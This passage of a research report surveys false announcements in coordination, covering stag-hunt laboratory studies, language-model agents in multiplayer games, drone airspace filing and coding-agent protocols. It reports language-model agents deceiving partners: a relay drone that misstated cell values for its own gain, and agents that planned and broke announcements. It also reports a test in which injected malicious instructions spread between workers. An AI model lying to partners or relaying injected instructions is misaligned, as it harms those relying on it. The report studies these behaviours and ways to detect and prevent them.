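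Eighteen university students each played three games with each of three agents, in random order. One agent looked for the shortest path and ignored the students' marks. Another used only the next marked square, and only to choose between moves that otherwise seemed equally good. The third used the whole marked path. The students won 10 more of their 54 games with the whole-path agent than with the shortest-path agent, and three more than with the next-square agent. They also found the whole-path agent less frustrating and less demanding to play with, though some were annoyed when it seemed to ignore the path they had marked.

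A difference of three wins in 54 games could easily be due to chance. The study also doesn't show that the length of the request caused the difference, because the next-square agent used marks only to break ties, while the whole-path agent gave them a bonus. Chen and colleagues' simulations are a cleaner comparison, because two computer players received a bonus in both cases, either for the first marked square alone or for the whole path. They needed an average of 46.3 steps with the first square and 44.2 with the whole path, about 5% fewer.

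Agents can also learn through training what to tell each other. Chen and colleagues contrast their method with one that Woojun Kim, Jongeui Park and Youngchul Sung published in 2021. In that method, each agent predicts how its surroundings and the other agents will behave, simulates its own next steps and sends the others a compressed version of them. Unlike the marked paths, these messages are declared intent, because they describe what the sender expects to do. But the agents must train together to learn to use them. Chen and colleagues add that few learned methods produce messages with a clear meaning for the task, which a human partner would need.

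## Experiments: false announcements by people and by language models

The coding agents that broke their promises gained nothing by it. Researchers have also studied people and language models in games where a player can gain from a false announcement. Many experiments with people use the stag hunt, which Aumann used to argue that a hunter would announce "stag" whatever she meant to do.

### Stag hunts in the laboratory

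In the laboratory version, two people, anonymous to each other, each choose one of two neutrally labelled actions that stand for stag and rabbits. They earn points, which the experimenter exchanges for money.

Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992, *Communication in Coordination Games*) compared play with no messages, with a message from one player, and with messages from both. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997, *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*) and Charness (2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*) then chose payoffs to test Aumann's objection.

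| Game | Both hunt stag | Stag, partner hunts rabbits | Rabbits, partner hunts stag | Both hunt rabbits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooper and colleagues; Clark and colleagues' Game I | 1,000 | 0 | 800 | 800 |
| Clark and colleagues' Game II | 1,000 | 0 | 900 | 700 |
| Clark and colleagues' Game III | 1,000 | 0 | 700 | 900 |
| Charness (three versions) | 90 | 50, 10 or 0 | 80 | 70 |

The objection applies to Game II and to Charness's games, where a rabbit hunter earns more if the partner hunts stag and is therefore tempted to lie by saying "stag". It doesn't apply to Cooper and colleagues' game, because a rabbit hunter there earns 800 points whatever the partner does and has no reason to lie.

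Messages worked well in the game without that temptation. According to Charness, in the last 11 of Cooper and colleagues' 22 rounds, no pair without messages hunted the stag together. When one player could send a message, 53% of pairs did, and when both could, 90% did.

Clark and colleagues recruited 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester for Games I and II. Each played ten rounds, always with a new partner. In half the sessions, both players first completed the sentence "I intend to choose", and the instructions made clear that they didn't have to keep to it. Players announced "stag" about equally often in the two games (86% and 81% of the time), but they were much less likely to mean it in Game II. Of the 130 times that both players announced "stag" in that game, both then hunted it only 32 times.

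The reasons for breaking an announcement also differed between the games. In Game I, 75% of the players who announced "stag" and then hunted rabbits had a partner who had announced "rabbits", so they were adjusting to a conflict. In Game II, only 26% had such a partner.

Charness ran sessions with 252 people in Barcelona and got a very different result. In each round, one player in each pair marked an intended action on a slip of paper, and the partner received it before either of them chose. Of these senders, 95% announced "stag", and nearly all of them then chose it. The results were almost the same whether hunting stag alone paid 50, 10 or nothing.

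In other sessions, Charness had the senders record their choice before writing the announcement, and their partners knew this. Joseph Farrell had suggested that Aumann's objection would be strongest in this case. Most senders still announced "stag", but many of them had already chosen rabbits. Of the six groups of players, two hunted stag nearly all the time, two soon switched almost entirely to rabbits, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. The difference between these sessions and those without messages was not significant in Charness's strictest statistical test.

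| Experiment | Both hunted stag, no messages | Both hunted stag, with messages | "Stag" announcements kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clark and colleagues, Game I | 2% | 70% | 87% |
| Clark and colleagues, Game II | 5.5% | 18.5% | 45% |
| Charness, announcement before choice | 16% | 86% | 94% |
| Charness, choice before announcement | 16% | 38% | 57% |

The players in Barcelona might have felt bound by something they had put in writing. To test this, Charness had another group play a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same paper slips. In that game, 79% of senders announced that they would cooperate, but only 10% of those did. Their partners cooperated after only 9% of these announcements.

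### Why the two tests disagree

The difference in payoffs can't explain why messages worked so much better in Barcelona than in Manchester. When Charness repeated the experiment with the payoffs from Game II, 84% of pairs still hunted the stag together.

The number of senders may have mattered, since both players sent messages in Manchester but only one did in Barcelona. Charness suggests that simultaneous messages are harder to interpret. But Cooper and colleagues found that two messages worked better than one, and in Game II most agreements failed even when the two messages matched. Charness also mentions that a written message may be more credible than one on a computer screen and that the two groups of players may have had different beliefs about each other.

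Different beliefs about partners could explain why the results differed between Manchester and Barcelona. In Game II, as in Aumann's example, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than 87.5% likely to do the same. In Manchester, players hunted stag only half the time after both had announced it, so it was sensible to hunt rabbits. In Barcelona, with the same payoffs, about 90% of players hunted stag after a "stag" message, so it was sensible to join them. Either pattern can sustain itself once players expect it. If beliefs do explain the difference, a designer can't predict from the payoffs alone whether a new population of agents will be able to rely on announcements.

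### A relay that misstated values

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a language-model agent that could gain by lying about facts. Two simulated drones explore a grid in which each cell is worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator sends a list of four target cells to one drone, the relay, which can see the whole map. The relay forwards the list, with a value for each cell, to its partner, which can't see the map. The partner chooses a cell, and the relay then chooses from the rest.

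Both drones had instructions to maximise the team's total score first and their own score second. Nobody told the relay to lie, but its second goal gave it a reason to lie, because a partner that knew the truth would take the best cell.

Huang and colleagues ran eight trials of four rounds each, all under the same conditions. Overall, 72 of the relay's 128 reports were false (56%), and the share ranged from 38% to 75% across trials. Most of the distortions were small, such as reporting a 2 as a 1 or a 1 as a 2.

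Huang and colleagues describe one case in detail. In each of its four rounds, the list contained one cell of each value. The relay always reported the cell worth 1 as a 2, and its partner always took it. The relay then took the cell that was really worth 2, which it had reported as 1, 0 or −1. The relay finished with 8 points and its partner with 4. Their total of 12 was the highest possible, so the lies harmed the partner without lowering the team's score.

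The relay falsified values but never announced which cell it would take, so this isn't direct evidence about false declarations of intent. At the crossing, the equivalent would be drone A telling drone B that B's detour is shorter than it is.

The experiment also had no comparison condition in which the relay's only goal was to help the team, so it can't show how many of the false reports the incentive caused. Some may have been mistakes. In the last round of the detailed case, the relay also reported a cell worth −1 as a 1, which brought it no obvious advantage.

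### What language models announce and what they do

Two studies by overlapping groups of researchers compare announced and actual choices directly. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned the announcements. They told a model what it had supposedly announced and what the other players had announced, then asked for its real choice. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on six games with three to five players. They instructed the models to maximise their own payoff and did not mention deception.

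On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. Many of these departures were sensible. If all five players have announced that they will go to a bar that is pleasant only when it's less than half full, one of them should stay at home. Models changed their action 73% of the time when they could gain without hurting the group, and 38% of the time when their gain would have hurt it. Most of the models rarely acknowledged in their written reasoning that they were breaking a promise. They hadn't made the promise themselves, so this result shows how far they treat an announcement as binding, but not how often they would choose to make a false one.

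Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played the same six games for ten rounds, with 20 repetitions for each combination of model and game. In every round, each agent first wrote a private plan. The agents then made public announcements one after another, and finally each chose an action in private. Four of the games have the following rules:

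- **Restaurant bill:** each agent orders a cheap or an expensive dish and they split the bill equally. Everyone does better if all order cheap dishes, but each gains by ordering an expensive one.
- **Crowded bar:** going out pays 10 if at most two of the five go, and otherwise −5. Staying at home pays nothing.
- **Shared lake:** each agent catches up to five fish. If the total exceeds 15, the lake collapses and nobody gets any.
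- **Joint project:** each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5. Each earns three times the lowest effort in the group, minus twice its own.

The table gives the share of announcements that agents broke when all five used the same model, followed by their average payoff.

| Game | Highest possible average payoff | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| restaurant bill | 3 | 97%; 2.00 | 27%; 2.00 | 98%; 2.99 |
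| crowded bar | 4 | 49%; −0.88 | 37%; 0.71 | 99%; 0.01 |
| shared lake | 3 | 74%; 1.12 | 54%; 1.15 | 10%; 2.05 |
| joint project | 5 | 15%; 0.62 | 0%; 5.00 | 25%; 2.44 |

No model was consistently honest or dishonest. The instructions again told the agents to maximise their own outcome, without asking them to deceive anyone. However, each agent had to plan both what it would do and what it would say, and was later asked for its "ACTUAL action". This wording may have suggested to the models that their actions could differ from their announcements.

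In the conditions where agents broke the most announcements, their private plans had already described more than 90% of the deviations. For example, an agent might write that it would announce a cheap dish and order an expensive one. Shi and colleagues caution that a written plan may not reflect how the model reaches its decision.

A broken announcement doesn't always hurt the other agents. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents announced expensive dishes but ordered cheap ones, which gave everyone nearly the highest possible payoff. Keeping announcements doesn't guarantee a good result either. The Claude agents broke every announcement in the first round of that game but only 6% in the second, because they began to announce the expensive dishes they were already ordering. Their payoff stayed at about 2.

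The bar game is the one most like the drones' crossing, since some agents have to give way to others. The agents spoke in turn, so the first two could have announced that they would go and the other three that they would stay at home. No agent could then have gained by doing something other than what it had announced. None of the models came close to the average payoff of 4 that this plan would have produced. The Llama agents almost always announced that they would go, then stayed at home. Language models can therefore fail to coordinate through announcements even when an honest plan would be stable.

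### Whether receivers discount announcements

In other tests, Shi and colleagues mixed models from different companies. In the restaurant game, the Llama agent tended to order a cheap dish when the others announced that they would, while GPT-5.2 and Claude mostly ordered expensive dishes regardless. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, compared with 2.62 for the Claude agents. Among four GPT-5.2 agents, it earned 0.82, compared with 2.37 for the GPT-5.2 agents.

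These gaps appeared in the first round and persisted through all ten. Speaking last, after hearing everyone else's announcement, widened them. But in groups of two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned more, so these results don't show that Llama agents always treat announcements as true.

El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026), in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, tested the receivers more directly by programming one agent to lie. Four agents, each using a different model, played a stag hunt for five rounds. Each got 10 points if all four hunted stag. An agent that hunted hare always got 3, and one that hunted stag got nothing if any other agent hunted hare. Before choosing, every agent broadcast one word. The programmed liar always said "stag" and always hunted hare, so no agent could ever get the 10 points.

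The other agents hunted stag 98% of the time in the first round but only 43% in the second, so on average they discounted the messages quickly. But the models differed greatly. Mixtral and DeepSeek-V3 switched to hunting hare for good after the first betrayal in every trial. Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 usually went back to hunting stag at some point, even though they sometimes mentioned the betrayal in their written reasoning. They earned an average of 0.45 points per round, while the models that switched for good earned 2.42.

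A liar that cheats only half the time is harder to deal with. In the trials with such an agent, the others chose to hunt stag 61% of the time, and all four succeeded together in 12% of rounds. The liar earned 2.64 points per round, and the other agents earned 2.37.

Agents may also distrust honest messages. In trials without a programmed liar, El Mir and colleagues let each agent see messages from only two of the other three. All four agents hunted stag in 5% of rounds when they were told about this restriction, and in every round when they weren't. The researchers suspect that the warning made agents worry about players they couldn't hear from. But the second version also left the number of players out of the instructions, which may have contributed to the difference.

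Messages can help even if nobody checks whether they're true. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) used four small open-weight models and had pairs of agents play four games, including a stag hunt and a Prisoner's Dilemma. When the agents could exchange one-sentence messages before each round, they changed their action between rounds 18.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% without messages. Messages also raised the share of rounds in which both agents cooperated by 26 to 30 percentage points in each game.

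Lorè and colleagues didn't measure how many messages were true. The improvement also looks large partly because some of the models behaved so strangely without messages. For example, 92% of the Qwen agents without messages changed their action every round. Even so, agents that stick to one action are easier to plan around, whether or not their messages make them predictable.

### False announcements and good-enough outcomes

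None of these experiments gave the players acceptance limits or asked them to report any, so they provide no direct evidence about how often agents lie to a planner that stops at the first acceptable plan. The payoffs provide some indirect evidence about how much false announcements hurt an agent that would settle for an adequate result.

In the stag hunt, a player can secure a modest payoff without believing anyone. Hunting rabbits in Game II guarantees at least 700 points. Players who relied on announcements were trying for 1,000, and many of them hunted stag alone and earned nothing. One player hunted stag alone in 47% of pairs with messages, compared with 27% without. Based on the outcomes that Clark and colleagues report, players earned an average of about 638 points per round with messages and 649 without, both less than they would have earned by always hunting rabbits. In Game I, where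 a rabbit hunter had no reason to lie, messages raised average earnings from 684 points to 886.

In Game III, people seem to have used announcements to settle for second best. Two rabbit hunters earn 900 points each, only 100 less than two stag hunters, and a player who intends to hunt rabbits wants the partner to know it. About half of the announcements were "rabbits". When both players announced rabbits, they kept the agreement 21 times out of 22, compared with 18 out of 25 for agreements on stag. Clark and colleagues present this as a failure to reach the best equilibrium. For players willing to accept 900 points, agreeing on rabbits was a reliable way to get an adequate result, but the players were not asked what they would accept.

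Among the language-model experiments, the shared lake comes closest to testing good-enough planning, because any total catch up to 15 fish is safe. The Llama agents caught about two fish each when they could have had three. This left room for error, and their lowest payoff in any round was one fish, so the lake never collapsed. The GPT-5.2 and Claude agents broke more than half of their announcements and averaged barely more than one fish. The comparison suggests that a safety margin helps, but the models differed in other ways too, so a better test would use one model and vary the margin.

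The drones at the crossing also have a safe choice, since each can detour without exceeding its limit. If B's limit were three minutes instead of five, B would lose that choice and have to rely on A's promise to detour. The stag hunt experiments suggest that B's chances would depend heavily on whether A could gain from a false promise and how reliably agents like A had kept past promises.

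## Working systems and prototypes that require intent before action

In parts of the Dallas suburbs, the delivery companies Flytrex and Wing declare which airspace each drone will use, and when, before it takes off. If another flight has already claimed that airspace for the same time, the new flight has to take a different route or wait. Researchers have built prototypes with similar rules for coding agents, factories and power grids. Agents in these systems have less freedom than players in the stag hunts, who could announce anything and then do as they liked. How much less depends on what the system checks.

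### Filing a volume of airspace

The technical rules for the Dallas flights come from *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548), which the standards organisation ASTM published in 2021. The standard calls a drone's declaration an operational intent, which consists of one or more volumes of airspace, each with a start and an end time. Two operational intents conflict if a volume from one shares even a single point with a volume from the other while their times overlap.

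A delivery drone usually needs a chain of volumes along its route, while a drone inspecting a building site may need only one large volume. The volumes include margins for wind, navigation errors and late departures, so that the drone stays inside them for a required share of the flight.

Operators file through software called a service supplier, which does the following:

1. It turns the planned flight into volumes.
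2. It asks a shared directory which other suppliers manage flights nearby.
3. It fetches the operational intents of those flights and compares them with its own.
4. If it finds a conflict that the regulator doesn't allow, it changes the route or the time and compares again.
5. When no such conflict remains, it files the operational intent, which other suppliers can now find.

The directory also keeps version numbers, which show whether a supplier has seen the latest filings. This deals with a problem that cheap talk left open, where both drones at the crossing announce "direct" at the same moment. In the directory, one filing arrives first, and the other supplier has to read the updated filings before it can file.

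The regulator decides which flights have priority, and a lower-priority flight must plan around a higher-priority one. If the regulator also forbids conflicts between flights of equal priority, the flight that filed first keeps its airspace. Some regulators may instead let recreational pilots share airspace and keep their drones apart by eye. The suppliers then only notify the pilots of the overlap.

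Suppose drone A files the direct route first. B's supplier finds the conflict and files the detour instead, because it is conflict-free and within B's limit. This is satisficing because B needs a conflict-free route that its owner will accept, and nobody checks whether A could have detoured more easily. If B had no acceptable route, it would have to wait or stay on the ground. ASTM expects this to happen to some flights and deliberately lets each supplier choose its own search method.

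Suppliers also need to know little about each other's drones. A volume allows for how accurately a drone flies, so other suppliers can avoid it without knowing the drone's performance or its operator's reasons. The volume still shows where the drone is going, and Chin, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2021) warn in *Protocol-Based Congestion Management for Advanced Air Mobility* that operators may be reluctant to share even that for privacy reasons.

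### When a drone leaves its volume

Every operational intent has one of five states.

| State | Meaning | Must it avoid other flights' volumes? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | the supplier has filed the plan | yes |
| Activated | the operator is using the plan | yes |
| Nonconforming | the drone is outside its volumes, or is early or late | no |
| Contingent | the drone can no longer follow its plan | no |
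| Ended | the operator has finished with the airspace | does not apply |

When a drone leaves its volumes, its supplier adds new ones that cover where the drone may go and notifies the suppliers of nearby flights. Those suppliers can then ask for its current position. Anyone planning a new flight must avoid both the old and new volumes. An operator whose existing flight overlaps the stray drone's volumes decides for itself whether to reroute. If the drone returns to a conflict-free plan in time, it becomes Activated again. Otherwise it becomes Contingent, and from then on its operational intent can only end.

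The added volumes are exempt from the ban on conflicts because they have to show where the drone really is. An operator could abuse this exemption by deliberately flying outside its volumes to take airspace it couldn't have obtained through the ordinary check. Test software from InterUSS, an open-source project, guards against the easiest form of this abuse. It checks that a supplier can't file a flight as Nonconforming or Contingent from the start, and that one supplier can't alter another's filing.

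Detecting that a drone has left its volumes in flight depends partly on its operator's honesty. The drone's supplier compares the volumes with position reports from the drone, or the operator does the monitoring if the regulator approves. Other suppliers can request the drone's position only after its own supplier has marked it as Nonconforming or Contingent. An operator that sent false positions could therefore let its drone leave its volumes without this system detecting it, though another drone's sensors might still do so.

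A separate service tracks each operator's flights over time and warns the operator if its drones leave their volumes too often. Likely causes include badly drawn volumes and wrong assumptions about what the drone can do, so the service is useful against honest mistakes as well as deliberate violations.

But this monitoring only detects volumes that are too small. If an operator draws its volumes twice as wide as necessary, its drones will rarely leave them, and it will look more reliable than a careful competitor. ASTM intends volumes to be as small as safety allows and warns that larger ones waste airspace, but the monitoring can't show which operators follow that advice.

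### What is flying in late 2026

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, gave the first authorisations for shared drone airspace near Dallas in 2024. The drone companies manage the airspace themselves under FAA supervision. In the wider evaluation that followed, operators and suppliers sign a letter of intent to share data, and the FAA limits flights to uncontrolled airspace up to 400 feet (about 120 metres) above the ground.

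Flytrex and Wing have coordinated flights there since May 2025. *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026) gives Flytrex's figures for January and February 2026, when the two companies made about 8,000 delivery flights in overlapping airspace around Little Elm and Wylie. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, a Wing site is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's operations. The suppliers removed every overlap between plans, and Flytrex reports no conflicts.

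This shows that two competitors can run the procedure every day at a useful scale. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the standard defines a conflict as an overlap between plans, and suppliers must remove forbidden overlaps before take-off. Even 8,000 flights without a near miss would only show, with 95% confidence, that near misses happen less than about once in 2,700 flights. The figures don't include how many flights the companies delayed or rerouted, or how often drones left their volumes.

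ASTM estimates that avoiding overlaps before take-off makes collisions between drones 100 to 1,000 times less likely. The estimate depends mainly on how many operators take part and how often drones leave their plans. NASA (2024) has proposed a way to test whether a supplier's conflict detection is good enough. The method calculates the risk of a collision between any two volumes, then checks whether the service keeps the overall risk below a target.

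The American system still depends on case-by-case permission. According to AIN's *FAA's BVLOS Overhaul Approaches Finish Line* (2026), a supplier needs a letter of acceptance from the FAA, tied to specific waivers or exemptions. A proposed rule, Part 146, would replace these letters with certification. Its companion, Part 108, would allow routine flights beyond the pilot's sight without individual waivers. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the final version of Part 108 had been under White House review since July 10, 2026. The legal deadline for issuing it is December 7.

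European countries are gradually introducing drone traffic management, which is called U-space there. The European Union's rules also give airspace to whoever asks first, but guidance on the rules allows local authorities to limit how far ahead of take-off operators can request authorisation.

### Filing early and reserving too much

Under first come, first served, traditional air traffic controllers give priority to the aircraft that arrives first, but in drone traffic priority goes to the operator that files its request first. Aviation Today (2023) calls this "first-requested, first-served". An operator can therefore improve its position by filing earlier, even if it won't fly any sooner.

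For *Market Design for Drone Traffic Management*, Seuken, Friedrich and Dierks (2021) interviewed ten people from regulators, public bodies and companies, and analysed the incentives. Most proposals for drone traffic management let operators reserve airspace for free and cancel later. They argue that once the airspace becomes crowded, this gives operators an incentive to reserve as much as they can, as early as they can.

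At the crossing, A might not know when its next order will come in, so it could file the direct route for all 18 ten-minute periods of a three-hour afternoon and cancel the ones it doesn't need. If it uses only three, the other 15 may force B to detour unnecessarily. None of these filings is clearly false, because A might have flown in any of those periods.

A regulator could look for such behaviour in the data. ASTM sets no fairness requirements but requires suppliers to log information for future ones, and some European proposals rely on monitoring. Seuken and colleagues doubt that this will work, and compare it to school admissions. In many cities, parents have learned to rank first a school that is likely to accept their child, even if they would prefer another. The records then suggest that nearly everyone gets their first choice. Drone records could mislead in the same way. If B expects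 A to have taken the crossing, it will file the detour straight away, and the data will show no competition for the crossing.

Giving priority to whoever files first can cause waste even when everyone is honest. Seuken and colleagues give the example of a surveyor who could fly at any time of day but books a slot far in advance, which blocks an urgent delivery. In *Fairness in Decentralized Strategic Deconfliction in UTM*, Evans, Egorov and Munn simulated two operators in overlapping areas who avoided conflicts by changing departure times. Shorter notice and heavier traffic led to significant imbalances in delay, according to a summary by CNA (2023), an American research organisation. A restaurant can't file before a customer orders, so its drones would tend to face longer delays.

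An operator might also reserve airspace to harm a competitor. Seuken and colleagues describe a company that takes costly detours to fill the airspace its competitor needs, and note that airlines have behaved similarly. A limit on reservations per operator would help only if one company couldn't register as several operators.

*Blockchain-based traffic management for Advanced Air Mobility* (2022) proposes that operators pay a deposit for each flight and get part of it back depending on how closely the flight follows its plan. This would discourage operators from filing for flights they never make, if the system counted a cancelled flight as a deviation from the plan. Somebody would also have to judge which deviations to excuse, since the proposal exempts those caused by events such as a bird strike.

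Others would use auctions, with payments designed to encourage operators to report truthfully. The auction in *Incentive-Compatible Vertiport Reservation in Advanced Air Mobility* (2024) allocates landing sites to air taxis whose operators might misreport both how much they value a slot and how many slots they need. Artificial credits can replace money so that rich companies can't simply outbid poor ones. *Privacy Preserving Mechanisms for Coordinating Airspace Usage in Advanced Air Mobility* (2024) simulates 20 air taxis using credits to request routes between seven sites in Northern California.

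Credits don't remove the basic trade-offs. In *Dynamic Auction Mechanisms in a Closed-Credit Economy*, Kim and Su (2026) study airports where airlines already hold landing slots and trade them for credits as capacity changes. They prove that no mechanism can always meet four aims at once: no airline gains by misreporting, no airline loses by taking part, no alternative is better for one airline without being worse for another, and the credits balance in a way that protects airlines that don't trade. Their own auction guarantees only that no airline loses by taking part and that the credits balance.

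Markets also require operators to report what each flight is worth, which operational intents made unnecessary. The system needs this information to decide whether the surveyor or the delivery should get the airspace, but operators can misreport it more easily than a route. First come, first served with a limit on early filing seems a reasonable choice while the airspace is mostly empty. The evidence from two companies near Dallas is not enough to tell whether it will still be reasonable when dozens of companies compete for the same rooftops.

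### Intent without agreement on the road

Road vehicles rarely have time to reserve space in advance. SAE's J3216 standard defines four classes of cooperation and separates sharing intent from seeking agreement.

| Class | What a vehicle does | What others must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A: status-sharing | reports its position and what it senses | nothing in particular |
| B: intent-sharing | reports what it plans to do | nothing in particular |
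| C: agreement-seeking | proposes a joint plan | accept or refuse, and keep to what they accept |
| D: prescriptive | receives an instruction, for example from a road authority | obey it |

An operational intent is a Class B message, so the first drone to file one doesn't need anyone's agreement, but a rule requires later drones to plan around it. A car that announces a merge has no such right. A false announcement helps it only if other drivers choose to make room, and they will see within seconds whether it merges. Over-reservation is therefore a greater danger in drone traffic, where a declaration made days earlier can keep others out of the airspace.

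### Declaring which files an agent will change

Coding agents have a similar problem when they work for different people on the same code. Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, propose a protocol, published in April 2026, for agents whose principals have no authority over each other. The name stands for Multi-Principal Agent Coordination. A program called the coordinator manages each session:

1. **Announce:** each agent states its objective, its scope (the files it expects to change), a priority and an expiry time.
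2. **Detect:** the coordinator compares the scopes of all active announcements.
3. **Report:** if two scopes overlap, the coordinator sends both agents a conflict report.
4. **Resolve or freeze:** the agents can accept or dispute the reported conflict, and can refer it to an arbiter. If nobody resolves it before a deadline, the coordinator blocks all changes to the disputed files.
5. **Commit:** an agent reports each change with a digital fingerprint of the file before and after. If someone else has changed the file in the meantime, the coordinator rejects the report, and the agent has to redo its work on the new version.

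Qian and colleagues tested this on a small web application with two agents based on Anthropic's Claude, one working for Alice and one for Bob. Alice's agent chose to fix a fault in how login tokens expire, which affected the authentication files auth.py and auth_middleware.py. Bob's agent intended to remove duplicated code from those files and models.py. The coordinator reported the overlap before either agent had changed anything. Alice's agent argued that a security fault should come first, and Bob's agreed to wait. When Bob's agent tried to commit, its fingerprints still matched the old files, so the coordinator rejected the change and the agent repeated its work on Alice's version.

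The two agents ended up taking turns on the disputed files, which also worked better than simultaneous editing in the ParallACT experiments. With MPAC, agents have to take turns only where their scopes overlap, so a hundred agents working on different files wouldn't have to queue.

In a separate benchmark, three agents reviewed a proposed change that affected three connected parts of a program. Qian and colleagues ran the task once with MPAC and once with a "traditional" process.

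| | Traditional process | MPAC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| total time | 131.76 s | 27.38 s |
| agents' thinking time, added together | 63.11 s | 57.13 s |
| waiting and rework, added together | 68.65 s | 3.02 s |

The task finished 4.8 times faster with MPAC, but the baseline was weak. The baseline agents worked one after another, with a human role passing information between them, while the MPAC agents worked at the same time. If the baseline agents had divided their 63 seconds of thinking equally and worked in parallel, they would have needed about 21 seconds, plus any rework, so parallel work alone could explain most of the improvement.

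A fairer baseline would be three agents that work in parallel without announcing anything. The benchmark would also need to measure the quality of the reviews, since parallel agents can finish quickly and still produce work that doesn't fit together. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a single run is only a demonstration and plan a larger study.

An agent could gain from a false announcement in several ways. It could claim more files than it needs, as a drone operator might over-reserve airspace, although the expiry time limits how long the claim lasts. It could call any change an urgent security fix. It could also avoid a conflict report by leaving models.py out of its announcement, then change the file anyway. The fingerprint check would catch this only if another agent had changed models.py in the meantime. An agent that only wants to obstruct others could dispute a conflict until the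 files freeze, though it couldn't change them either.

Qian and colleagues tried to make the rules hard to evade. An agent can't appoint itself arbiter or get round a freeze by leaving out the reference to its announcement, and their tests include 66 attempts to break such rules. The protocol also links each action to a principal, so people can check afterwards who did what. But it assumes an honest coordinator, and they leave a full analysis of lying participants to future work. The protocol also requires agents to announce their intent before acting only in its strict version, and the basic version just recommends it.

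The coordinator can miss conflicts even when agents announce their plans honestly. It compares lists of files, so it won't detect that a change to one file breaks code in another that nobody listed.

### Checking the work against the declaration

The coding agents in CooperBench often ignored what their partners announced or broke their own promises. *AECP* (Artifact-Exclusive Communication Protocol; Xue, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) gives agents less choice about both. Agents in a team can't message each other and have to communicate through structured records, which the surrounding software then acts on.

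A lead agent divides a new program among several workers. Each worker declares in a contract what its part will offer the others, such as the names of functions and the inputs they take. The software turns the contract into placeholder code, so other workers can build on a part before it is written. When a worker submits its finished code, a checker compares it with the contract.

Suppose a contract specifies that a document reader will list its problems under the name "errors", but the code calls the list "_problems". The checker rejects the code, and the worker must either correct the code or revise the contract. If the worker revises the contract, every worker that depends on the changed item must read the new version before finishing.

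Workers also record useful discoveries in notes, for example that a function returns nothing for an unknown user. The software shows a note to other workers when they open the relevant code, so they don't have to remember an earlier message. A worker can attach a small test to its note, and the software blocks the note from being published if the test disproves it. In one set of runs, the software blocked 14% of attempted notes this way.

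Xue and colleagues tested the protocol with five models on three benchmarks in which agents build a whole program from a description. They compared it with a single agent and with two other kinds of team. The table gives the average share of hidden tests that the programs passed.

| | All models and benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.8, Doc2Repo | Claude Opus 4.8, NL2Repo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| one agent | 47% | 71% | 65% |
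| three workers, free messages | 41% | 52% | 51% |
| three workers, a manager merges their code | 48% | 68% | 66% |
| three workers, AECP | 52% | 70% | 68% |

The comparison with free messages is the most informative, because those teams used the same plans, tools and division of work. AECP raised their average score by 28% and cut their running time by 16.5%. But AECP combines notes, contracts and checks, so the scores don't show how much the contracts contributed. When Xue and colleagues added the parts one at a time, they measured token use, which contracts reduced by 13%.

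The advantage over a single agent is much smaller. With Claude Opus 4.8, the differences in the table are within the normal variation between runs, and across all models the AECP teams used 46% more tokens than a single agent. Teams helped most on large programs. When Xue and colleagues let the leader choose the number of workers for each of 104 tasks, it used a single worker for 39 of them, and the average time fell by 19% with no loss of quality.

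The checker rejected 16% of submissions in one set of runs, and in 54% of tasks at least one submission broke its contract. As in CooperBench, the agents had nothing to gain from breaking their promises.

A contract also leaves out much of what code does. The checker reads the code without running it and skips anything it can't check that way. It compares the names and order of a function's inputs but not their default values, so it would have missed the wrong default setting that caused the Jinja failure in CooperBench.

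A worker whose code breaks its promise can revise the contract to match the code. AECP ensures that the workers who depend on the promise see the change, but it doesn't prevent the change or make them adapt their code.

Removing free messages also blocked one kind of attack. Xue and colleagues gave one worker malicious instructions, disguised as a compatibility requirement, and told it to pass them on. In teams with free messages, the instructions reached other workers in 19 of 20 cases, and those workers acted on them in eight of those cases. With AECP, the instructions never reached other workers because the compromised worker couldn't send messages. Xue and colleagues didn't test whether an attacker could hide instructions in a contract, a note or the shared code.

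### Declared goals in factories and power grids

Factories increasingly run separate programs for production, energy and transport, each with its own goals. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) proposes a shared register of what these programs intend. The paper's "intentions" are broader than declared intent, because they can include goals and requirements as well as planned actions.

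In their example, a production scheduler registers a high-temperature batch from 14:00 to 16:00 that will use about 92% of the plant's peak electrical load. An energy manager registers a limit of 80% between 13:00 and 17:00. A language model translates both sentences into a fixed format. Ordinary software compares them, finds that the batch would exceed the limit by 12 percentage points, and suggests starting it at 17:00 or reducing its power. Without the register, the conflict would appear only once the batch was running.

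Markaj and colleagues have tested this one scenario on a simple simulation of the plant's load. The system only gives advice, which the programs or their human operators can reject. The researchers chose this design partly to keep an unpredictable language model away from safety-critical controls.

The scheduler could avoid a warning by declaring 80% and then using 92%. The plant's meters would show the excess, but only after the batch had started. The energy manager could declare a limit of 70% to keep some power in reserve, and the register wouldn't show that the manager would have accepted 80%. Markaj and colleagues plan to compare declared intentions with what the programs do, but haven't built this yet. Their system can also register the wrong intention if the language model misunderstands a sentence, so they plan to have operators confirm each translation.

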